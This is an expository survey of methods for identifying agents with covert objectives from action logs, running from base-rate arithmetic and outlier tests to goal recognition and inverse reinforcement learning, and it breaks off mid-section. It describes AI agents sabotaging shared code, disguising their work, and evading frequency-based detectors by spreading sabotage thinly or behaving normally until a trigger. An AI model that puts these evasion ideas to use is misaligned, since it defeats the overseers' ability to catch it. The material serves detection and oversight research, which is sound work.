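# Detecting agents with covert objectives from their behavioural traces in multi-agent environments

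## The question and what an observer can see

A covert objective is a goal that an agent acts on, or will act on later, while hiding it from those who watch it or work with it. The agent can be a person, a firm or a program. When one of several agents in a shared environment has such an objective, an observer who has only a record of what they all did may want to identify that agent. The record may not contain enough information to do so. Relevant work comes from statistics, game theory, studies of financial markets, games with hidden roles, and experiments on language models. Some of these models have a hidden objective that begins to affect their behaviour only when a certain condition, called a trigger, is met.

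Suppose ten software agents maintain the code of an online shop, sharing a repository, a task list and a test server. Nine of them only try to build what the shop's owner asks for. The tenth does this too, but it also has a secret goal of leaving a weakness in the login page for an outsider to use later. Almost all of its work that week is ordinary, such as fixing bugs and reviewing the others' changes. On Thursday it rewrites eleven lines of the login code, and on Friday the owner opens the log.

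Shared workspaces like this exist, and some are far larger. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents running a model from the AI company Anthropic, which shared a code repository and a database while they wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An offline monitor reviewed every action. The research group AI Digest (2026) has deliberately introduced saboteurs in its AI Village, a standing experiment in which language-model agents with their own computers share a group chat. In a contest that ended in March, twelve of them built a role-playing video game together. Each morning every agent secretly rolled a die, and any that rolled a 1 spent the day as a saboteur, trying to slip a reference to an egg into the game unnoticed. The agents could call four meetings a day and vote out a suspect, rightly or wrongly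 (Tekofsky, *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*).

### Three tasks

The shop's owner could be asking whether any covert agent is present (detection), which agent it is (identification), or what some agent is trying to achieve (goal inference). People probably conflate these questions because a flagrant case answers all three at once, but most cases are not flagrant.

With ten agents and at most one of them covert, either none is covert or one of the ten is. Detection means deciding whether any agent is covert, while identification means assuming that one is and choosing which. A random guess at identification is right one time in ten. Some experimental designs test only identification. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) prompts its auditor model to name the malicious agent and, if none is obviously malicious, to "decide on one agent anyway". An auditor with those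 instructions will accuse an agent even when all ten are innocent. The AI Village contest was harder in this respect because the players could not assume that there was exactly one saboteur. Twelve dice produce an average of two saboteurs a day, but none on about 11% of days and at least two on more than 60%.

An observer can detect that something is wrong without being able to identify the agent responsible. If the shop's customer records turn up for sale and all ten agents commit code through one account, the owner knows there is a problem but not which agent caused it. Identification also requires a definition of the culprit, because damage can spread from one agent to another. *CASPIAN* (2026), which presents a monitoring system for teams of language-model agents, scores detection separately from attribution and labels several roles in a single attack. The origin is the agent that received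 the hostile instruction or the corrupted data. A bridge is the first other agent to carry the corruption to a new part of the team, and an amplifier is the agent whose output the largest number of later agents reuse. The harm may be easiest to see in a bridge's or an amplifier's part of the log, even though that agent may be working honestly with corrupted material.

Research on inferring an agent's goals from its actions is known as goal recognition. In the usual formulation, which *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (2022) sets out, the observer starts with a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each, then revises those probabilities after observing a sequence of actions. A goal missing from the list gets no probability however long the observer watches, and a covert objective is the sort of goal an observer may have failed to list. A single action is also weak evidence, because,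 as *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition* (2013) points out, an action is generally applicable to several goals. For example, rewriting eleven lines of login code is consistent with a repair, a tidy-up or a break-in. The owner might identify the right agent by noticing that it keeps returning to files outside its assignments, but never work out what it wanted there.

### What a trace contains

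A trace, or action log, is the time-ordered record of an agent's observable actions and the states in which it took them. In the shop, a state is the condition of the code and the task list at a given moment, and an action is an edit, a test run or an approval.

An agent produces its trace by following a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state that may be partly random. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey of methods for predicting what other agents will do, write the policy as P(a | H), the probability that the agent takes action a after a history H of observations. The observer never sees this function. The log contains only samples from it, for the histories that happened to arise. The agent's reward function is one step further removed from the log. It assigns a number to each outcome or action, higher for what the agent wants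 more, and so describes what the agent is trying to achieve, whereas the policy describes what it does.

Two agents can have different reward functions and still behave identically in every state the log covers. This may be true of a covert agent whose trigger has not yet occurred. If its policy matches an innocent agent's in all the recorded states, no analysis of the actions can tell the two apart.

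Logs are also incomplete for reasons unrelated to deceit. In Albrecht and Stone's poker example, players act on cards that nobody else can see, and a model of their play has to allow for that. An innocent agent with private information can make choices that look senseless from outside. In their robot soccer example, an observer may have to infer a pass from the ball's movement, so the "observed" action is itself an estimate.

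### Five levels of access

Observers differ in how much they have besides the actions. From least to most:

1. Actions alone. The observer reads the trace and nothing else.
2. Actions and messages. The observer also reads what the agents told one another, and can compare what an agent claimed with what it did.
3. The power to probe. The observer can set an agent a task, ask it a question or change its situation, and watch the response. An observer without this power is limited to passive observation.
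4. The agent's written reasoning. Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain-of-thought, before they act. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), these can reveal risks that do not show in the final output.
5. Internal activations, the numbers that a neural network computes on the way from input to output. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes one use of them: average the activations from runs known to be normal, then measure how far each agent in the team is from that average at each step.

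The strict question concerns the first level, which is the least an observer can have and often all they have. A shop owner who hires ten agents from ten suppliers cannot inspect the internals of any of them, and nobody can inspect those of a human trader. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers often have to rely on interacting with a deployed system, while the company's own teams may see everything inside it.

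The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box access are too loose to be of much help, and writers disagree about what grey-box means. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) define a grey-box investigator as one who has logs, prompts and records of tool use but cannot reach the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes some internals, such as activations, in grey-box access, and an evaluator with only black-box access may be able to read the chain-of-thought. A "grey-box" detector might therefore be working from a log or from a model's internals. A detector's success in reading activations does not show that the actions would have been enough, so each result needs its level of access stated beside it.

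Real access can also depart from the order of the five levels. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that an investigator may have the logs but not the system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model), or the weights but not the training data. They imagine an AI financial adviser that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and compare three investigations of the incident. The firm that deployed the adviser can correlate its logs and prompts. The company that built the model can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. A regulator with only the harmful outputs has to reconstruct the cause indirectly, and its conclusion deserves much less confidence.

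### How often an accusation is right

Most detectors give each agent a score, and the observer flags those above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more covert agents but also flags more innocent ones, which are called false positives. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the detector scores a random covert agent above a random innocent one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

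The AUROC compares one case drawn from each group, so it is the same whether half of all agents are covert or one in a million. The share of agents that are covert, called the base rate, strongly affects how likely an accusation is to be correct.

Take a base rate of 1 in 1,000, and a detector that catches 90% of covert agents and flags 1% of innocent ones. Among 100,000 agents, 100 are covert and 99,900 are innocent. The detector flags 90 of the former and 999 of the latter. Of its 1,089 accusations, 90 are right, which is about 8%. Bayes' theorem gives the same figure directly:

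P(covert | flagged) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083

The flag is still informative, because it multiplies the odds that an agent is covert by 90, from 1:999 to about 1:11. But covert agents are so rare that a flagged agent is still much more likely to be innocent. Catching every covert agent instead of 90% of them would raise the share of correct accusations only to 9%. For half of its accusations to be correct, the detector would have to cut its false positive rate from 1% to about 0.09%.

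The same detector looks very different in a small experiment with a planted saboteur:

| Base rate | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 6 (the AI Village die) | 95% |
| 1 in 10 (the online shop) | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

Computer security researchers encountered this problem long ago. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a modest computer installation that produces a million log records a day, twenty of which come from two break-ins. Even if a detector flagged all twenty and only one in 100,000 of the other records, about a third of its alarms would be false. Axelsson expected that staff who saw too many false alarms would soon ignore all alarms.

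Axelsson counted records, whereas the example above counts agents. A test that wrongly flags 1% of innocent actions can wrongly flag far more than 1% of innocent agents. If the errors are independent, an innocent agent that takes 100 actions has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once.

More evidence can compensate for a low base rate. If every flagged agent went through a second check with the same error rates, and the two checks erred independently, 89% of the agents flagged twice would have covert objectives. Independence is hard to achieve, because innocent agents that look suspicious often do so for a lasting reason, which will still be present when the same behaviour is checked again.

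### What does not count as a covert objective

An agent that breaks a login check through incompetence was still pursuing the team's goal, but its edit may be identical to a saboteur's. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* separates error from malice by using one auditor prompt to identify who made the error and another to identify who is malicious. The agents in the AI Village were less careful. Kozobarich recounts in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that one of them assigned the letters E and G to the untidy spacing in a colleague's code and read the result as a possible hidden egg signature. The group voted the colleague out, although it had never been a saboteur.

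An unusual role can also make an innocent agent stand out. In the team that Martin and colleagues describe, one agent was the lead and 999 were helpers. The lead's job was to split up the problem and hand out the parts, and the helpers were instructed to expect work from it. A test that looked for the agent least like the rest would likely have picked the lead, even though it was doing what its designers asked. An observer who knows each agent's role can allow for this, but logs do not always record roles.

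Agents can also have rival interests that they pursue openly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) studies settings in which several people each send their own agent to share a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. Each agent pushes for its own user, sometimes in ways that harm the other users, and everyone involved can know this. Such conflict may leave much the same marks on a trace as sabotage does. Sabotage differs in that the agent hides its objective, and its actions alone may not show that it is hiding anything.

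A goal can also be unknown to others without being hidden from them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes three agents that were each told to translate the same program into a different language and were initially unaware of one another. None had a covert objective at first, but each soon mistook the others' work for deliberate obstruction. Some then disguised their own work as a rival's, which made their goals covert even though their assignments had not changed.

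## How many actions it takes to pick out the odd agent

For a simplified version of the online shop, statisticians can say how long the logs must be to pick out the covert agent. Suppose there are only a few kinds of action, such as "edits the login code" or "does something else". Each innocent agent chooses its actions at random with the same fixed probabilities, called the typical distribution π. The covert agent chooses with different probabilities, μ. The observer has M logs of n actions each, knows that exactly one comes from μ, and has to identify it from the actions alone. Li, Nitinawarat and Veeravalli (2013), in *Universal Outlier Hypothesis Testing*, named this problem outlier hypothesis testing and worked out how fast the chance of a wrong answer shrinks as the logs get longer.

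### The distance between two ways of behaving

The more π and μ overlap, the longer the observer needs. The Bhattacharyya distance measures the overlap:

B(π, μ) = −ln Σ √(π(a) μ(a))

The sum runs over every kind of action a. If the two distributions are identical, the sum is 1 and B is 0. As they become less similar, the sum falls and B rises.

If the observer knows both distributions, the best method is to compute, for each agent, how probable all the logs would be if that agent were the covert one, and accuse the agent for which this probability is highest. If there are only two kinds of action and the covert agent edits the login code more often than the others, this means accusing the agent with the most login edits.

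Say agent 1 is covert. The observer will prefer agent 2 only if the logs are at least as probable with agent 2 as the culprit. Call the ratio of those two probabilities R, so that the mistake requires R ≥ 1. The logs of agents 3 to 10 cancel out of R, because both hypotheses treat those agents as innocent. That leaves two logs of n actions. Each action in them multiplies the expected value of √R by Σ √(π(a) μ(a)), which is exp(−B), so the expected value of √R is exp(−2nB). A quantity that is never negative cannot reach 1 with a probability greater than its expected value, so the chance of preferring agent 2 is at most exp(−2nB). There are M − 1 innocent agents who could be mistaken for the culprit, which gives

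P(wrong agent) ≤ (M − 1) exp(−2nB)

Li and colleagues proved that 2B is the best possible exponent: no test can make the error fall at a faster exponential rate.

To get the error down to 1% with ten agents, the observer needs n = ln(9/0.01) / 2B, or about 6.80 / 2B. *Universal Outlier Hypothesis Testing via Mean- and Median-Based Tests* (Geiger, Koch and colleagues, 2026) uses two pairs of action rates as examples, one close together and one far apart. In the shop, each rate could be the share of an agent's actions that touch the login code.

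- At 10% against 15%, the sum is √(0.10 × 0.15) + √(0.90 × 0.85) = 0.9971, so B is 0.00289. About 1,180 actions per agent are enough.
- At 80% against 30%, the sum is √(0.80 × 0.30) + √(0.20 × 0.70) = 0.8641, so B is 0.146. Here 24 actions per agent are enough.

B is symmetric, so it doesn't matter which rate belongs to the covert agent. The figures slightly overstate the number of actions needed because they come from an upper bound on the error. For the 10% and 15% rates, a normal approximation gives a figure closer to 800 actions than 1,180.

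The number of actions needed per agent depends mainly on B. It grows only logarithmically with the number of agents, so going from ten agents to 1,000 raises it from 1,180 to about 1,990. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.01% with ten agents has almost the same effect.

### When most of the covert agent's work is ordinary

The saboteur in the shop spends most of its week fixing bugs. Suppose that it acts like an innocent agent most of the time and follows a different distribution, ν, in a fraction ε of its actions. Its overall distribution is then μ = (1 − ε)π + εν. For small ε,

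B ≈ (ε² / 8) Σ (ν(a) − π(a))² / π(a)

B has no term proportional to ε because probabilities have to add up to 1. Extra login edits mean fewer actions of other kinds, and the two effects on the sum cancel to a first approximation. That leaves the squared term, so halving ε divides B by about four, and the observer needs a log about four times as long.

For a worked case, let innocent agents edit the login code in 10% of their actions, and let the covert agent do so in 60% of the actions it devotes to its own goal. With ten agents and a 1% error target, the exact formula for B gives:

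| Share of actions serving the covert objective (ε) | Overall rate of login edits | Actions needed per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 21 |
| 10% | 15% | 1,180 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 4,330 |
| 2.5% | 11.25% | 16,500 |
| 1% | 10.5% | 100,000 |

Halving ε from 10% to 5% multiplies the number of actions required by 3.7, and halving it again multiplies the number by 3.8. The factor approaches four as ε gets smaller. By the time the observer can be confident, the log contains about 118 covert actions if ε is 10% and about 1,000 if ε is 1%. So a slow saboteur will do more damage than a hasty one before an observer who relies on frequencies alone identifies it.

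The task can be much easier than the table suggests if there is an action that innocent agents never take. If no honest agent would ever switch off the login check, a single log entry showing that an agent did so is enough to identify it, however ordinary its other actions were. Li and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that every action has a nonzero probability under both distributions, since otherwise the answer can be trivial.

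Timing also affects how many actions the observer needs. Suppose the log covers a forty-hour week, and the covert agent behaves normally except in one hour, when its rate of login edits jumps from 30% to 80%. Its average rate over the week is 31.25%, and an observer using that average would need about 37,000 actions per agent to notice the difference. An observer who compares single hours needs only about 37 actions per agent in each hour, or roughly 1,500 per agent over the week. There are then 400 agent-hours to choose from rather than ten agents, but the number of actions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The observer does have to guess in advance that the misbehaviour will come in a burst, and about how long the burst will be.

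### When the observer does not know what normal looks like

So far the observer has known both π and μ, but a shop owner is unlikely to know how a saboteur divides its time. Li and colleagues showed that an owner who knows only π can still achieve the exponent 2B by accusing the agent whose log differs most from π. They measure the difference by relative entropy, which for a log with action frequencies γ is D(γ‖π) = Σ γ(a) ln(γ(a)/π(a)).

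Not knowing π is a bigger handicap. An observer who knows neither distribution can use a generalized likelihood test, which replaces the unknown probabilities with the best estimates from the logs. The observer sets aside agent 1, averages the other nine logs, and adds up how far each of the nine is from that average. After repeating this for every other agent, the observer accuses the one whose removal leaves the remaining logs most alike.

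This works with three or more agents. With only two, either could be the odd one. The error falls exponentially whenever π and μ differ, but the rate can be well below 2B, and with three agents no test can do better for every pair of distributions. If a test achieves a rate of 2B for one pair, its error does not fall exponentially when the innocent and covert agents swap distributions.

As the number of agents grows, the pooled average gets closer to π and the exponent approaches 2B, but this can take a large team. Li and colleagues give a lower bound on the exponent for each team size, and for rates of 10% (innocent) and 15% (covert), it is zero until there are about 190 agents. The test may well do better than that bound, but the figure of 1,180 actions for ten agents depends on knowledge that the shop's owner probably lacks.

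Geiger and colleagues simplify the procedure with a mean-based test, which averages all the logs, including the covert agent's, and flags the agents furthest from the average. It achieves an exponent of 2B if the team is large compared with the length of the logs and covert agents are a vanishing share of the team. If covert agents make up a fixed share, they shift the average towards their own behaviour and the exponent drops, reaching zero when they are half the team. The median shifts less, so the median-based test uses the median frequency of each kind of action across the agents, rescaled so that the medians add up to 1. One version estimates π from the first part of each log and looks for outliers in the rest. It achieves 2B with a probability that approaches 1 as the logs grow.

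In simulations with 500 logs of 250 actions each, the mean-based test did worst unless covert agents were rare. A simpler median test that uses the whole log for both steps generally beat the version that splits the log between them, although Geiger and colleagues could not derive the simpler test's exponent. Both of their approaches also take little computation. The generalized likelihood test requires checking every possible set of covert agents, which is easy for one covert agent among 1,000 but means checking more than 10²³ sets for ten.

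All these tests assume that the observer knows how many covert agents there are. Li and colleagues found that detecting whether any agent is covert is harder than identifying one known to be present. When "nobody is covert" is a possible answer, no test can make both false alarms and misses fall exponentially for every μ, even if the observer knows π. For false alarms to fall exponentially, the observer has to tolerate some fixed amount of deviation from π, and a covert agent whose μ lies within that tolerance will go undetected however long the log is. Their test therefore requires a margin of evidence before accusing anyone and shrinks that margin slowly as the log grows. Misses then still fall exponentially, but false alarms go to zero more slowly.

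If there may be several covert agents, each with its own distribution of actions, and the observer does not know how many there are, no test can make the probability of error fall exponentially with the number of actions in every case. This is true even when at least one covert agent is certain to be present. Li and colleagues warn against reading too much into this result, because it assumes that each covert agent could behave in any way, and in practice the observer will know something about what they might do.

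### Real agents and the three assumptions

The calculations assume that actions are independent, that innocent agents are identical and that the covert agent does not adapt. None of these assumptions quite holds for the ten agents in the shop.

An agent with a login bug to fix will edit the login code many times in a row. If each task produces ten actions of the same kind, a log of 1,180 actions contains only 118 independent choices, and the observer needs about 11,800 actions to be as sure as before. Counting frequencies also ignores the order of the actions and the states in which the agent took them. A saboteur might edit the login code exactly as often as everyone else, but always just after the reviewer has finished. B would then be zero for a test based on frequencies, even though the pattern is in the log.

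The assumption that innocent agents are identical is probably the most damaging. In *Exponentially Consistent Low Complexity Tests for Outlier Hypothesis Testing with Distribution Uncertainty*, Diao, Wang and Zhou (2025) let each innocent agent have its own distribution near π, and each covert agent its own near μ. They require the smallest distance between an innocent and a covert agent to be greater than the largest distance between two agents of the same type. Otherwise, they say, no test can reliably identify the covert agents.

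Suppose the innocent agents' rates of login edits range from 7% to 13%, depending on their jobs, and the covert agent's rate is 15%. The covert agent's rate is two percentage points above the highest innocent rate, while innocent rates differ from each other by up to six. An observer who knows neither distribution has no good reason to suspect the 15% agent rather than the 7% one. A longer log would let the observer estimate all ten rates more accurately, but it would not provide such a reason.

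When the groups are far enough apart, clustering can handle variation among innocent agents. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2017), in *Linear-Complexity Exponentially-Consistent Tests for Universal Outlying Sequence Detection*, point out that the generalized likelihood test cannot handle such variation, and offer tests that group similar logs. The version for a known number of outliers starts from an arbitrary log and ranks all the others by their distance from it. The log in the middle of the ranking is very likely innocent, because most agents are, so the observer uses it as a first estimate of normal behaviour. The observer then flags the logs furthest from it, averages the rest for a better estimate, and repeats. Diao and colleagues adapt this procedure to allow for a known amount of variation, and find that its guaranteed performance gets worse as the variation grows.

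*Exponentially Consistent Low-Complexity Outlier Hypothesis Testing for Continuous Sequences* (2026) extends the approach to continuous measurements, which could let an observer use data such as the time between edits. It still assumes that all innocent agents share one distribution.

μ is fixed in all of this work, but an agent that knows which frequencies the observer is counting can change them. Until a covert objective is triggered, μ equals π and B is zero.

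### Adding up suspicious encounters

A detector can use more than frequencies by keeping a running score of how an agent behaves towards others. *Detection of Suspicious Behavior from a Sparse Set of Multiagent Interactions* (Kaluža, Kaminka and Tambe, 2012) tested this in a simulated airport. Each run had 100 agents, one of them a passenger trying to cross the terminal while avoiding security staff. A single detour doesn't prove that a passenger is avoiding security, since innocent passengers turn round too.

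The detector first picks out the moments when a passenger comes near a member of staff. It compares each encounter with two statistical models, one trained on ordinary passengers and one on suspicious passengers, to estimate how likely it is that the encounter was suspicious. It then combines these estimates into a score for the passenger. Kaluža and colleagues argue that a suspicious act should count for more if the same person has done something suspicious before, so they don't treat the encounters as independent, though that would be simplest. In their example, a full U-turn in front of a police officer scores 1. A half-turn scores 0.5 on its own but 1 if the person has already made a U-turn, so the two acts total 2 instead of 1.5. The score decays during a run of normal encounters, but more slowly for a passenger with more suspicious encounters on record.

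With ten security staff in the terminal, and at the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms, this detector caught 90.5% of suspicious passengers, and 90.5% of the passengers it flagged were suspicious. The version that assumed independence caught 85.7%, and only 58.1% of its flags were correct. In a separate test on simulated drivers, some of whom zigzagged between lanes, accuracy rose with log length, as expected from the theory. The F1 score, which combines the share of culprits caught with the share of flags that are correct (maximum 1), rose from 0.63 with 25 observations to 0.95 with 100.

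The airport results look less impressive at a realistic base rate. Kaluža and colleagues resampled their data so that one passenger in five was suspicious. To catch every suspicious passenger, their best detector had to flag 21.7% of the innocent ones. In the original simulation, with one suspicious passenger among 90, that rate would mean about 19 false accusations for each correct one. The escalating score would presumably also penalise an innocent passenger who habitually turns round, since it treats repetition as evidence of guilt.

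Another detector saw only each passenger's own movements, without the positions of the security staff. It caught 66% of the suspicious passengers, but only about 10% of its flags were correct. Suspicious passengers stood out by how they moved in relation to other people. This suggests that the shop's log should record what the other agents were doing at the time of each edit.

The detector had a considerable advantage, though, because it trained on examples of the behaviour it was looking for. The researchers, advised by security officials, programmed the simulated passenger to avoid staff, on the theory that stress makes people keep their distance. They concede that a highly trained adversary might behave normally.

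### Learning what a normal decision looks like

An observer with no examples of covert behaviour can still learn how innocent agents behave and look for departures from it. *OIL-AD* (Wang, Erfani and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network on normal traces to predict an agent's next action from its recent states. This is imitation learning, because the network learns to act as the normal agents do. Since its predictions take recent states into account, the method does not need actions to be independent.

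The method uses the trained network to compute two measures for each stretch of a new trace. The first is how much worse the agent's actions were than the ones the network rates best in the same states. The second is whether the agent seems to be making progress, based on the value the network assigns to each state, which should tend to rise as a normal agent nears its goal. The method flags any stretch whose two measures fall outside the range found in normal traces.

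Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated lunar lander, taxis in the Chinese city of Chengdu, and cargo ships and tankers in the Bass Strait, off Australia. They created the anomalies themselves by changing the route or policy, or by adding random noise.

| Setting | Normal goals | F1, changed route or policy | F1, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | One | 99.8% | 98.0% |
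| Taxis | Three destinations | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Ships | Many destinations | 39.6% | 45.5% |

The method beat every rival tested in all three settings, but its score for the ships was less than half its score for the lander. The paper attributes the poor result for ships to the variety of normal voyages, which differ in destination and speed and are not confined to roads. Fewer than three in ten of the ships flagged for a detour had made one. This is the problem of innocent agents that differ from one another, and a more sophisticated model of each decision did not solve it. Ten software agents, each with a different job, may be more like the ships than the lander.

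The artificial detours were also large, replacing 60% of a normal taxi or ship route. That is a far bigger deviation than eleven lines of code in a week's work. The researchers also tuned each method's settings for the best F1, which an observer cannot do without knowing which traces are anomalous.

Examining a longer stretch of actions made the measure of action quality worse at catching detours, which are concentrated in one part of the route, and better at catching random noise, which is spread over all of it. An observer therefore has to choose a length before knowing which kind of misbehaviour to expect.

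The method also needs traces that the observer already knows are innocent. The shop's owner could use last month's log, but if the covert agent was already active then, the network would learn to treat some of its sabotage as normal.

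## Inferring an agent's goal from its actions

The tests so far are meant to identify an agent that behaves unlike the others. An observer could instead study each agent individually and try to infer its goal. This should be easiest when the agent doesn't try to hide its goal, but even then its actions may fit several goals equally well.

### Choosing from a list of goals

Suppose the observer has a complete list of the goals an agent might have and knows what it costs to reach each of them. If agents tend to take cheap routes, the route an agent takes is evidence of where it is going. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, apply this idea to agents moving around a map, where cost usually means distance. For each goal g, they take the cost of the best route from the agent's current position n and subtract the cost of the best route from its starting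 point s:

Δ(g) = cost(n, g) − cost(s, g)

The more progress the agent has made towards g, the lower Δ(g) is. If all the goals were equally likely at the outset, the simplest way to turn this into a probability is

P(g | n) ∝ exp(−Δ(g))

Suppose an agent starts at square (0,0) of a grid and moves one square at a time, north, south, east or west. Its goal is either (6,0), which is 6 steps away, or (6,4), which is 10 steps away. After three steps east it is at (3,0), and the goals are 3 and 7 steps away. The agent is three steps closer to both goals (Δ = −3), so each has a probability of 50%.

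If the agent now steps north to (3,1), Δ becomes −2 for (6,0) and −4 for (6,4), and the probability of (6,4) rises to 88%. If it keeps going east instead, the two goals stay equally likely all the way to (6,0), because that square is also on a shortest route to (6,4). The observer has to wait to see whether the agent stops there.

The tie arises because the formula compares the lengths of routes but not their number. Only one shortest route leads to (6,0), whereas 210 lead to (6,4), and 35 of those begin with three steps east. An agent that chose among the shortest routes at random would begin that way one time in six if it were going to (6,4), and every time if it were going to (6,0). Bayes' theorem would then give (6,0) a probability of 86%. An earlier formula by Ramírez and Geffner, which Masters and Sardina simplified, also favours (6,0), because an agent going there could not have avoided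 any of those squares without a detour.

The percentages are less reliable than the ranking. Masters and Sardina use a flatter curve than the exponential. Their curve always ranks the goals in the same order as the exponential does, but it gives (6,4) a probability of only 53% after the step north.

Masters and Sardina also proved that the ranking depends only on where the agent started and where it is now. The cost of the journey so far is the same whichever goal the agent has, so it cancels out. An airport could therefore work out in advance which gate a passenger at any spot in the terminal is most likely to be heading for. The two researchers give a formula for the radius around a goal within which that goal is certain to rank first. On the grid this radius is four steps for (6,4) and zero for (6,0). An observer who didn't see the agent set out can use a variant from *Probabilistic Active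 Goal Recognition* (2025), which starts from prior probabilities and adds up the cost differences between successive sightings.

But ignoring the route discards evidence. A passenger who zigzags between a dozen gates gets the same ranking as one who walks straight to the same spot. In the simulated airport that Kaluža and colleagues studied, detours distinguished suspicious passengers from the others.

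Formulas that do account for the route can get worse as the agent's behaviour makes less sense. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) describes an agent that sets off towards one of three goals, stops partway and walks in circles. At one setting of Ramírez and Geffner's formula, the probability of the first goal rises from 42% before the circling to 48% after ten loops, although circling is not evidence for any goal. Masters and Sardina propose a formula that keeps the ranking of the goals but moves their probabilities closer together as the route becomes less efficient for every goal.

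Agents also have habits that distances do not capture. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, imagine someone whose grocery store is to the northeast and whose workplace is to the southeast. This person always starts the walk to the store by going north through a park. If they start by walking east, distance alone does not favour either destination, but their habit suggests they are going to work.

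The GRAIL method learns a separate policy for each goal from recorded trips, then checks which policy best predicts a new trip. Elhadad and colleagues recreated the park example on a small grid, showing the observer between 20% and 40% of each trip. All three versions of GRAIL identified the goal every time, while a method that had learned only efficient routes did no better than chance. A harder test had six possible goals and agents that made needless turns, and the observer saw 30% of each trip. The best version of GRAIL had an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.57 for the rival method.

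GRAIL needs recordings of agents pursuing each goal on the list. The owner of the online shop has plenty of logs of agents fixing bugs, but probably none of an agent planting a weakness in the login page.

### Working backwards to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does not require a list of goals. The observer tries to estimate the agent's whole reward function from its actions, in four steps:

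1. Describe the environment as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another.
2. Estimate the agent's policy by counting how often it took each action in each state.
3. Assume some rule by which the agent's choices follow from its rewards. The usual one is that it maximises its total reward, counting a reward one step in the future as worth only γ times as much as one now, where γ is less than 1.
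4. Search for a reward function that would lead such an agent to adopt the estimated policy.

But the search in step 4 has many answers. For example, a constant reward function is consistent with any trace, because every policy is equally good when every action earns the same reward. The computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out in 1998 that the problem has no unique solution, even for an observer who knows the agent's policy perfectly.

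Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions fit a given policy. They assume that the agent likes to keep its behaviour somewhat random. On top of its reward f(s, a) for taking action a in state s, it gets a bonus of −λ log π(a|s), which is larger for actions it rarely takes. This is called entropy regularisation. The best policy for such an agent uses every action sometimes, but favours the better ones:

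π(a|s) = exp( [f(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)] / λ )

Here s′ is the next state, and V(s) is the value of state s, meaning the total that the agent can expect to collect from that point on. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The observer can estimate π from a long enough log, but the log contains no direct information about V. Cao and colleagues proved that whatever values the observer chooses for V, the formula produces a reward function that explains the policy perfectly.

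An agent's policy does not contain enough information to determine its reward function. With 100 states and five actions, a reward function consists of 500 numbers, but the policy provides only 400 independent numbers, because the five action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The 100 missing numbers are the values of the 100 states.

For an example, suppose that an agent in the shop chooses its next task by opening the login code half the time and some other file half the time. If it opens another file, it is immediately ready to choose again. If it opens the login code, it spends one step there first. Let λ be 1 and γ be 0.9, and give the state in which the agent chooses a value of 0. Two of the many possible explanations are:

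| | No interest in the login code | Wants to be in the login code |
|---|---|---|
| Value of being in the login code | 0 | 10 |
| Reward for opening the login code | −0.69 | −9.69 |
| Reward for opening another file | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Reward for the step spent there | 0 | 10 |

An agent whose goal is to be in the login code loses an extra 9 units of reward to get in and gains 10 one step later, which are worth 9 when it makes the choice. An agent with no interest in the code has no extra loss or gain. Both open the login code exactly half the time, so nobody could distinguish them from a log of this behaviour, however long.

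The two agents would behave differently if circumstances changed. Suppose the owner locks the login code, so that trying to open it returns an agent to where it started, and the agents know this. The agent with no interest in the code would still try half the time, since it has nothing to lose. The agent that wanted access would now lose 9 by trying and gain nothing, so it would try about once in 8,000 choices.

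Cao and colleagues proved that an observer who sees the same reward function at work under two different sets of transition probabilities, or two different discount factors γ, can recover the rewards up to an added constant, which never affects behaviour. The two situations must differ enough that no pair of non-constant value functions could account for both policies. In practice they should differ by much more, because an observer can only estimate the policies from a finite log, and if the situations are nearly alike, small errors in those estimates become large errors in the rewards.

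The shop's owner could probe the agent by locking the code, which would create a second situation. A passive observer must rely on circumstances changing by themselves during the period the log covers, and on the agent's goal staying the same when they do.

Many IRL algorithms still return a single answer because they have a default. According to Cao and colleagues, the popular maximum-entropy methods implicitly treat V as constant, which amounts to assuming the agent doesn't look ahead. In the shop, this would select the explanation in which the agent has no interest in the login code. The default seems a poor choice for detecting covert objectives, since a saboteur's edits are useful only for what they allow later.

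### Preferences or mistakes

Step 3 of the procedure also assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone cannot justify this assumption. In their model, the observer sees only the agent's policy, which results from a reward function and a planner, meaning whatever procedure turns the rewards into actions.

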